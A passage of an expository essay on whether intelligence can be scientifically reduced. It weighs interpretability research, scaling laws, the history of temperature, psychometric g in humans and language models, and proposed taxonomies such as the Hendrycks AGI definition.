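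### The case against starting from the parts

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that years of research on mechanistic interpretability have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, because the field rests on a flawed assumption. It points out that in March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading method for splitting a network's activity into features.

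Weather forecasting illustrates the argument against starting from the parts. Forecasters talk about fronts and areas of low pressure, and a list of air molecules would not help them. A short explanation of a very large system has to leave out nearly everything, and the behaviour people care about may depend on thousands of small influences that no summary can capture, rather than on a few parts they can name. In that case, the quickest way to find out what the system will do might be to run it.

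*If Anyone Builds It* partly agrees. It says a language model may have no complete and short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places. But it compares this to a burning log. Chemists found out what fire is, even though nobody may ever be able to predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that intelligence, like fire, has one process behind it, and the different ways of playing chess make that less obvious.

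The claim that interpretability has provided no insight seems too strong. Before researchers traced the two paths, nobody could have learned how Claude adds by asking it, because its own explanation was wrong. The complaint about scale is much more convincing, because a method that works for a quarter of selected prompts is far from explaining a model.

Defenders also reply that they don't study a network unit by unit. They look for features and causes that run through many units, which are already larger than the "molecules" in the weather comparison. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space by asking what the model could say and then looking for the activity responsible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.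 On this view, a network that predicts well has picked up some structure in the world, so researchers can expect to find order inside it. That is plausible for addition, but less clear for a task like guessing which joke people will like, where the network may have picked up a vast number of weak hints.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have published a long list of their own field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the difficulty is conceptual, and that philosophers should help clarify the field's concepts and methods. The XOR results support this view, since no further experiment on that network would settle what should count as "the" explanation.

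### Laws without a list of parts

Ohm related voltage to current before anyone knew about electrons, and researchers have found some laws of this kind for networks. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable weights and D is the number of pieces of text in its training data. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives an L of about 1.94. Doubling the number of weights reduces the middle term by about a fifth. The formula includes no information about what any weight does.

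The constants are much less well established than those in physics. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, reanalysed data from the same study and got noticeably different values, and the values also change with the kind of network or text. More importantly, L is an average over all sorts of text, so nobody can use the formula to predict whether a model will be able to add, let alone that it will do so by two paths.

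Other laws describe the process of training, and one has a simple derivation. Training repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount equal to the slope times a chosen step size η. Near the bottom of a valley where the error is ½λx², the slope is λx, so one step changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in many networks, of different designs, the largest curvature rises during training to about 2/η and then stays near it, while the error still falls, though unevenly. With a step size of 0.01, the curvature settles at around 200. The researchers found this without interpreting any individual units.

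Theorists have shown that as the layers of a network become extremely wide, its training can follow an exact equation in which no individual unit matters. For a similar reason, physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. But in this limit the units barely change during training, so the theory leaves out feature learning, which is probably much of what makes real networks useful.

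A mature theory of this kind could be a reduction without a decomposition, like Newton's derivation of Kepler's law. It might derive which abilities a network will acquire, and in what order, from the structure of the training text. The present laws are far from that. They are much better at describing how well networks learn on average than what the networks have learned.

### Electrons and network parts

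All electrons are identical, so Thomson's and Millikan's measurements of the electron apply to every one. Interpretability researchers can't generalize this way from one AI model to another. Anthropic's account of how Claude adds numbers concerns one version, and the next may add differently.

It can be hard even to tell which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in another. A layer of 1,000 units can be reordered in about 10^2567 ways without changing what the network does, as long as each unit keeps its connections. "The seventeenth unit" therefore has no meaning outside a particular network. Two networks that start training with different random weights may also split the computation among their units differently.

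Networks trained separately on the same task don't always differ completely. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned to add as clocks do, starting again from zero after a fixed number. The networks turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles. Networks with different random starts used different sets of speeds for going round the circle, but the same general method. Another group soon found that changing the network's design could produce a different method for the same task. Researchers therefore have to compare several networks to find out which facts about them are general and which are accidents of one training run.

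It may be a mistake, though, to compare electrons with features. A network does have interchangeable parts, its multiplications and additions, and engineers understand these perfectly, just as a 6502 has thousands of transistors that all work in the same way. Electrons explain Ohm's law because the current in a wire is an average over an immense number of them, and it hardly matters which one is where. In a chip or a network, almost everything depends on how the parts are arranged, so a 6502 whose transistors were rearranged at random would no longer be able to add.

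## Whether intelligence is too fuzzy a concept to be reduced

Researchers can look for an adder in a chip because they know what addition is. They are much less sure what to look for to explain intelligence, and some people conclude that the concept is too fuzzy to reduce. Strictly, a fuzzy concept is one with borderline cases, but people who call intelligence fuzzy may also mean that the word covers several different things, or that intelligence has several dimensions, so nobody can rank all minds from least to most intelligent.

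### Clouds, jade and colours

A concept with borderline cases can still be reduced. Nobody can say exactly where a cloud ends, but meteorologists know that clouds consist of water droplets and ice crystals. This explains the blurred edge, because the droplets thin out gradually. Similarly, a good theory of intelligence might leave the honeybee as a borderline case and explain why it is one.

A concept is harder to reduce when its name covers several things. People treated jade as a single stone until 1863, when the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name covered two minerals. One is mainly a silicate of calcium and magnesium, the other a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Jade therefore can't be reduced to a single chemical formula, but each of the two minerals can be reduced to its own.

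It makes no sense to ask whether orange is more of a colour than blue, and it takes three numbers to specify exactly how a light looks. Maxwell and Helmholtz explained why three are needed by supposing, as the physicist Thomas Young had, that the eye has three kinds of receptor, which physiologists later found. They could explain colour vision even though colours can't be ordered on a single scale.

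### How "hot" became a number

"Hot" was once at least as vague as "intelligent", and it misled people too. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. In winter, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, because metal takes heat from the hand faster.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication", and one of his examples was replacing "warm" with temperature. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he wrote that the new concept should be exact, fairly similar to the old one, useful for stating general laws and as simple as these requirements allow. It needn't match the old concept everywhere, as when zoologists improved on the everyday concept of a fish by leaving out whales.

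In practice this took much more than a definition, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Suppose instrument makers mark the freezing and boiling points of water on several thermometers and divide the gap into 100 equal parts. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, the makers would need a thermometer they could already trust.

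In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this problem, without needing a theory of what heat is, by checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures, because the glass expands too. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

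That theory came soon afterwards. By 1860 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius and Maxwell had worked out that the temperature T of a gas, counted from absolute zero, is proportional to the average energy of its moving molecules:

½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT.

Here m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the average of its squared speed and k is a constant. At 20 °C, nitrogen molecules typically move at about 510 metres per second. People had used thermometers for more than two centuries before anyone could work this out.

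The formula applies to gases, but physicists also assign a temperature to the light in a furnace, though light has no molecules. Their general definition is 1/T = ∂S/∂E, the rate at which a system's entropy S grows with its energy E. Entropy measures how many arrangements the system can take. One reduction therefore covers very different mechanisms, as a theory of intelligence would have to if chips, networks and brains play chess in different ways.

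"Hot" also turned out to cover two quantities, heat and temperature. In the 1760s the Scottish chemist Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer, so the two had to be different.

The example of temperature is therefore a good reply to the claim that vagueness or ambiguity makes a science of intelligence impossible. It is a weaker reply to the objection that intelligence has several dimensions, because temperature has only one. If heat flows from A to B and from B to C, it also flows from A to C. If physicists had found objects that passed heat in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A, no thermometer could have put them in order.

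### Strength and strange intelligence

Scott Alexander thinks intelligence doesn't have to be as tidy a concept as temperature. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he argues that concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other contests. People use one word for all these claims because they are nearly always true or false together.

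Different tests of strength don't always agree. Tyson might beat Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at lifting, and it would be a mistake to insist that one of them must really be stronger. Similarly, Alexander thinks that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but that there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

This defence could be proved wrong, which counts in its favour. Alexander grants that if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights, people could fairly abandon the word "strength". He therefore compares correlations, which are 1 when two measurements rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when neither helps to predict the other. He gives 0.72 for verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and 0.76 for the grip strength of a person's two hands. The two scores are almost as closely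 related as the two grips, which is striking because both hands do the same job.

A correlation of 0.72 still leaves about half the variation in mathematics scores unexplained, since 0.72² is about 0.52. Alexander points out that some of the correlation comes from good schools, good health and skill at taking tests. A school that taught both Latin and juggling well would make skill in the two correlate as well. He also cites a test that gave Kasparov an IQ of 135, a score that roughly one person in a hundred reaches. That could seem surprisingly low for the best chess player in the world, or surprisingly high for someone who stood out only for chess.

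In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking minds on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and they see no natural way to list all the possible goals and environments or to decide how much each should count. One formula might score a system at 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different result.

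For example, suppose a program scores 90 out of 100 in mathematics and 20 in vision, while a person scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the person scores higher overall, 65 to 55. If mathematics counts three times as much as vision, the program scores higher, 72.5 to 57.5. But a mind that does better at everything scores higher with any weights, which is why nobody hesitates to call Einstein more intelligent than the toddler. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with Alexander less than it first seems, because he accepts that some pairs of minds can't be ranked. They think this will be true of many more pairs, especially when one mind is artificial.

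They expect AI systems to combine abilities far beyond those of people with errors that almost no person would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, and they call this "strange intelligence". They think such an error no more proves a general lack of intelligence than a person's falling for an optical illusion does. They also think it is unfair to measure every mind by the tasks people happen to be good at, since people can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

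This seems right about comparisons between very different kinds of mind. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that general intelligence is a unified phenomenon even in people. The lack of a single ranking doesn't establish this, because colours have no single ranking either, yet one system of three receptors explains how people see them. A century of test scores also provides evidence that general intelligence is unified in people.

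### One cause, many causes or mutual help

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single weighted total, which psychologists call the general factor, or g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

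Spearman thought that g was a single cause, a kind of mental energy. On his theory, each test score depends partly on g and partly on something peculiar to that test. If test i has a correlation of aᵢ with g, then two tests correlate with each other by

rᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ.

For example, three tests that correlate at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with g should correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 with each other. Spearman found that real scores fitted this pattern fairly well and took that as evidence of a single cause.

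In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist (not the J. J. Thomson who measured the electron), showed that the same pattern can arise without one. Suppose that the mind has N small, independent elements, each stronger in some people than in others, and that a test score is the total strength of the elements the test draws on. If two tests each draw at random on half the elements, they share about a quarter of them. Taking the variance of each element as 1, each score has a variance of N/2, and the shared elements give the two scores a covariance of N/4. The correlation is therefore

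r = (N/4) / (N/2) = 0.5.

If two tests draw on fractions p and q of the elements, their correlation is √p × √q. This is Spearman's formula, with √p in place of a test's correlation with g. Tests that draw on 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the elements correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, exactly as in Spearman's case. With ten tests that each draw on half the elements, a single total accounts for 55 per cent of the variation, which is well within the usual range, even though nothing in this imaginary mind resembles mental energy.

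The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. They suggested that abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, for instance, and reading enlarges her vocabulary. In the simplest case, with only two abilities, they end up at the levels

x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁,

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels each would reach without help and m is the strength of the help. Even if K₁ and K₂ are unrelated (and vary equally between people), the abilities will correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). If m is 0.27, this is about 0.5.

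So a correlation of 0.5 could come from one cause, from many overlapping ones or from abilities that support each other, which is another case of underdetermination. Krakauer separates "psychometric" g, the statistical pattern, from "psychological" g, a single capacity that causes it. He reports that independently designed sets of tests yield general factors that correlate above 0.95, so psychologists can measure the pattern reliably. But Thomson's model also predicts these high correlations, since any large set of tests will draw on nearly all the elements.

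Evidence about how abilities change over time could also help to choose between the theories. Mutualism predicts that someone with a high level of one ability will improve faster at another. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested nearly 800 adolescents and young adults twice, and found that those who started with higher scores in either vocabulary or reasoning improved faster at the other. Spearman's theory doesn't predict this without extra assumptions, although abilities could share a single cause and also improve each other.

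Even a complete explanation of g might leave most of intelligence unexplained, because g describes how people differ. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no g to measure, but people would still be intelligent. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, explains why the most important parts of intelligence probably vary little. If an eye needed five genes and only a fifth of people carried each one, 1 person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Evolution can build complicated organs only from genes that nearly everyone has, so studying the differences between people reveals little about most of the machinery of intelligence.

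Language models have a general factor as well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests. An earlier study, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found 65.6 per cent. Krakauer got 90 per cent for 19 models on five tests. Newer models tend to be better at everything, however, and when he removed this trend over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Models also learn from much of the same text, which could make their abilities rise together without any shared mechanism.

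Krakauer then removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, such as −0.80 between school arithmetic and doctoral-level science. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the negative correlations may largely result from the calculation itself. If a teacher compares each of a pupil's five marks with the pupil's own average, some have to be above it and others below. Removing the general factor has a similar effect. With five tests of roughly equal weight, it alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

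The general factor in models is some evidence against Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, because a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. But it can't be used to rank a model against a person, since the general factors in people and in models each come from comparisons within one group.

### Three lists of parts

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper divides intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Concepts draw on modalities such as vision, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation is a series of thoughts that works towards a solution. He insisted that the parts have jobs inside the mind, just as the heart has a job inside the body. An animal couldn't chase prey without a heart, but the heart's job is to supply the body with oxygen.

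This proposes a mechanism, since it describes parts, their jobs and how they are organised. But Yudkowsky had no working system to show that these parts together would produce intelligence. He was also sure that the list of parts could not be short and simple. He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one principle would explain everything, and wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles".

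Kevin Kelly's list is much longer. He thinks intelligence is a compound, as water turned out to be. In The Technium, he presents a "periodic table" of 49 cognitive elements that ChatGPT generated at his request. The columns are families such as perception, reasoning and learning, and the rows are stages in a cycle of thought. Colours show how well engineers can already reproduce each element. Kelly calls the table a prototype and expects it to have omissions and overlaps.

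Kelly's table compares poorly with the periodic table. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict an unknown metal with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 times that of water. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density of 5.9. Nobody can make such predictions from Kelly's table, because an element's position in it has no measurable consequences. One of its families, "Safety", also doesn't sound like a kind of thinking.

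The best-supported list is in Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how scores on different tests correlate. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, one version of that theory has 16 broad abilities, and they left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each of their ten abilities is worth up to 10 points:

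| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The totals also depend on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 points and the other abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would score about 44, and if storage didn't count at all, it would score about 63. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat intelligence as a flat checklist, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment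 before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the weights are still discretionary, even though the underlying theory comes from elsewhere.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of this. They write that other weights could be reasonable, that a system with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia, and that people should report the whole profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. But that comparison fits badly with adding up points, because GPT-5 would get 0 if its weakest part set the score.

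The ten abilities are classes of task, not mechanisms. "Mathematics" names a set of problems a system can solve, and two systems with full marks may solve them in unrelated ways, just as Claude adds 36 and 59 differently from a schoolchild. In Cummins's terms, explaining a mathematician's success by her mathematical ability is like explaining a chess champion's success by her good-move finder. Researchers can still use the list to decide where to look for mechanisms. For example, GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories because using the model doesn't change its weights.

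### Four reasons to expect an explanation

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons for thinking that people could one day understand intelligence. One is that people who declared something beyond understanding have usually been wrong. For example, the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within thirty years astronomers were identifying elements in stars from their light.

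Some claims of impossibility have held up, such as the claim that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. But mathematicians proved that claim, and nobody has proved that intelligence is beyond understanding, so the record still counts in Yudkowsky and Soares's favour. It doesn't show what kind of understanding to expect, though. Biologists refuted vitalism by working out an enormous number of chemical mechanisms, and they still don't have a short theory of life or an agreed definition of it.

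They also argue that regularity suggests there is something stable to understand. Our ancestors could have inferred this about fire, which burns in similar ways in many places. Intelligence also recurs, since every human has it, and much the same genes that let people chip handaxes later let them build nuclear reactors. If each task instead needed its own specialised brain area, as hive-building does in bees, there might be no general principles to find.

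Things that happen repeatedly usually have a stable cause, but that cause need not be simple. Ten thousand copies of a telephone directory are identical because they came from one press, but no short rule generates the numbers inside. People are similar partly because they inherited copies of the same genes, so the fact that every human is intelligent could be a regularity of this kind. Intelligence would be better evidence of a common principle if it had arisen several times independently, as it may have done in octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago.

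The example of the nuclear reactor is a stronger argument. Evolution could not have prepared a brain area for reactors, so the brain must have parts that work on tasks that did not exist when it evolved. But there might be three such parts or three hundred. Also, no single person invented the reactor. Krakauer points out that most distinctively human achievements came after the brain had stopped changing much, as people accumulated writing, mathematics and other tools. Some of the regularity may therefore be in the knowledge that libraries and schools pass on, rather than in individual brains.

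The genome limits how complicated the recipe for a brain can be. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. A description of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections would be far larger, though a growing brain also takes in information from the world. But a 750-megabyte recipe could still be much messier than Newton's laws.

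Another reason they give is that there is clearly something left to understand between single neurons and everyday explanations such as "Bob was angry with Alice". A mother can predict her child better than any formal model of the brain can, so she must know some structure that scientists haven't yet made explicit. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention patients with amnesia who repeat the same joke in the same words. Some stable process must produce the joke, even though the circumstances are never exactly the same.

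Both examples are good evidence that order exists, but not that anyone could describe it in terms of simple parts. A mother makes her predictions by recognising behaviour, and she may not be able to say how she does it. The repeated joke resembles the start of Donkey Kong, which the 6502 chip produced every time. Jonas and Kording's analyses of the chip's transistors still did not show how the chip worked.

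Finally, they point to progress researchers have already made. In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff showed how to make "simple" exact, by measuring an explanation by the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. By this measure, Maxwell's equations are simpler than "my neighbour is a witch; she did it", though many people would say the opposite. A program for the equations is short, but a program for a witch has to include a whole mind. The witch explanation is also compatible with too many outcomes. If she could equally well have caused any of a hundred compass readings, each has a probability of 1 per cent. If the equations give 90 per cent to the reading that occurs, that reading favours the equations by 90 to 1.

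This is probably the strongest of the four reasons because it is an example of the kind of understanding in question. Yudkowsky and Soares call such questions "solved", which slightly overstates the case because the length of a program depends on the choice of computer language, as it did for Legg and Hutter's measure. These results also describe how an ideal reasoner would weigh evidence, but they don't explain how a brain does it quickly and fairly well, just as the rules of addition don't explain how the cogs in a till work.

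Yudkowsky's views seem to have shifted in emphasis. In 2002 he warned against looking for a single essence of intelligence, while his later comparison with fire suggests that intelligence has a compact explanation. He could hold without contradiction that people can understand intelligence and that the explanation will be long. In that case, biology would be a better model for a science of intelligence than the physics of electricity.

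### Will the concept split or disappear?

The concept of intelligence may split, as "electricity" did into charge, current, potential and energy. One division dates from the 1940s, when the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. On average, fluid intelligence starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing into late middle age. So there may be no single answer to whether someone is more intelligent at 25 or at 60.

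Splitting intelligence in this way would probably make it easier to reduce, because researchers could look for one mechanism behind learning and another behind the use of what a person has learned. The two abilities still correlate in people, so doctors and teachers might keep using the word "intelligence" long after scientists had stopped.

Others want to replace the concept. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that people who evaluate language models measure generality, meaning average performance over a range of tasks, instead of intelligence. They imagine three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and finds nothing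 that fits.

Someone who believes in athletic intelligence would dispute the story's assumption that the sports have incompatible demands. If robots that were good at handball and badminton were usually good at polo too, engineers would have a reason to look for something that all three sports require. Averaging performance across the sports also doesn't avoid the problem of weights, because the result depends on how much polo counts.

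Robin Hanson takes a middle position in Overcoming Bias. He agrees that intelligence is clearly a meaningful concept for people today, because one dominant factor explains much of the difference in how well they solve problems. But he thinks a useful concept that also covers very different kinds of system "may just not be possible". This seems a fair summary of the evidence from tests, which is good for comparing minds of the same kind but thin for comparing different kinds.

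A vague word also causes practical problems. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Without any of these, nobody can check whether they are right.

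If scientists do drop the concept of intelligence, it may turn out to be like "weed" rather than like phlogiston, which didn't exist. Weeds exist, and botanists can explain how any particular weed grows. But a plant is a weed mostly because gardeners don't want it, so there is no chemistry of weeds in general. "Intelligent" could similarly be a name for whatever people find impressive in a mind. Yet many weeds also grow fast, produce a lot of seed and thrive in disturbed soil, and a botanist who studied only what gardeners dislike would have missed these shared traits.
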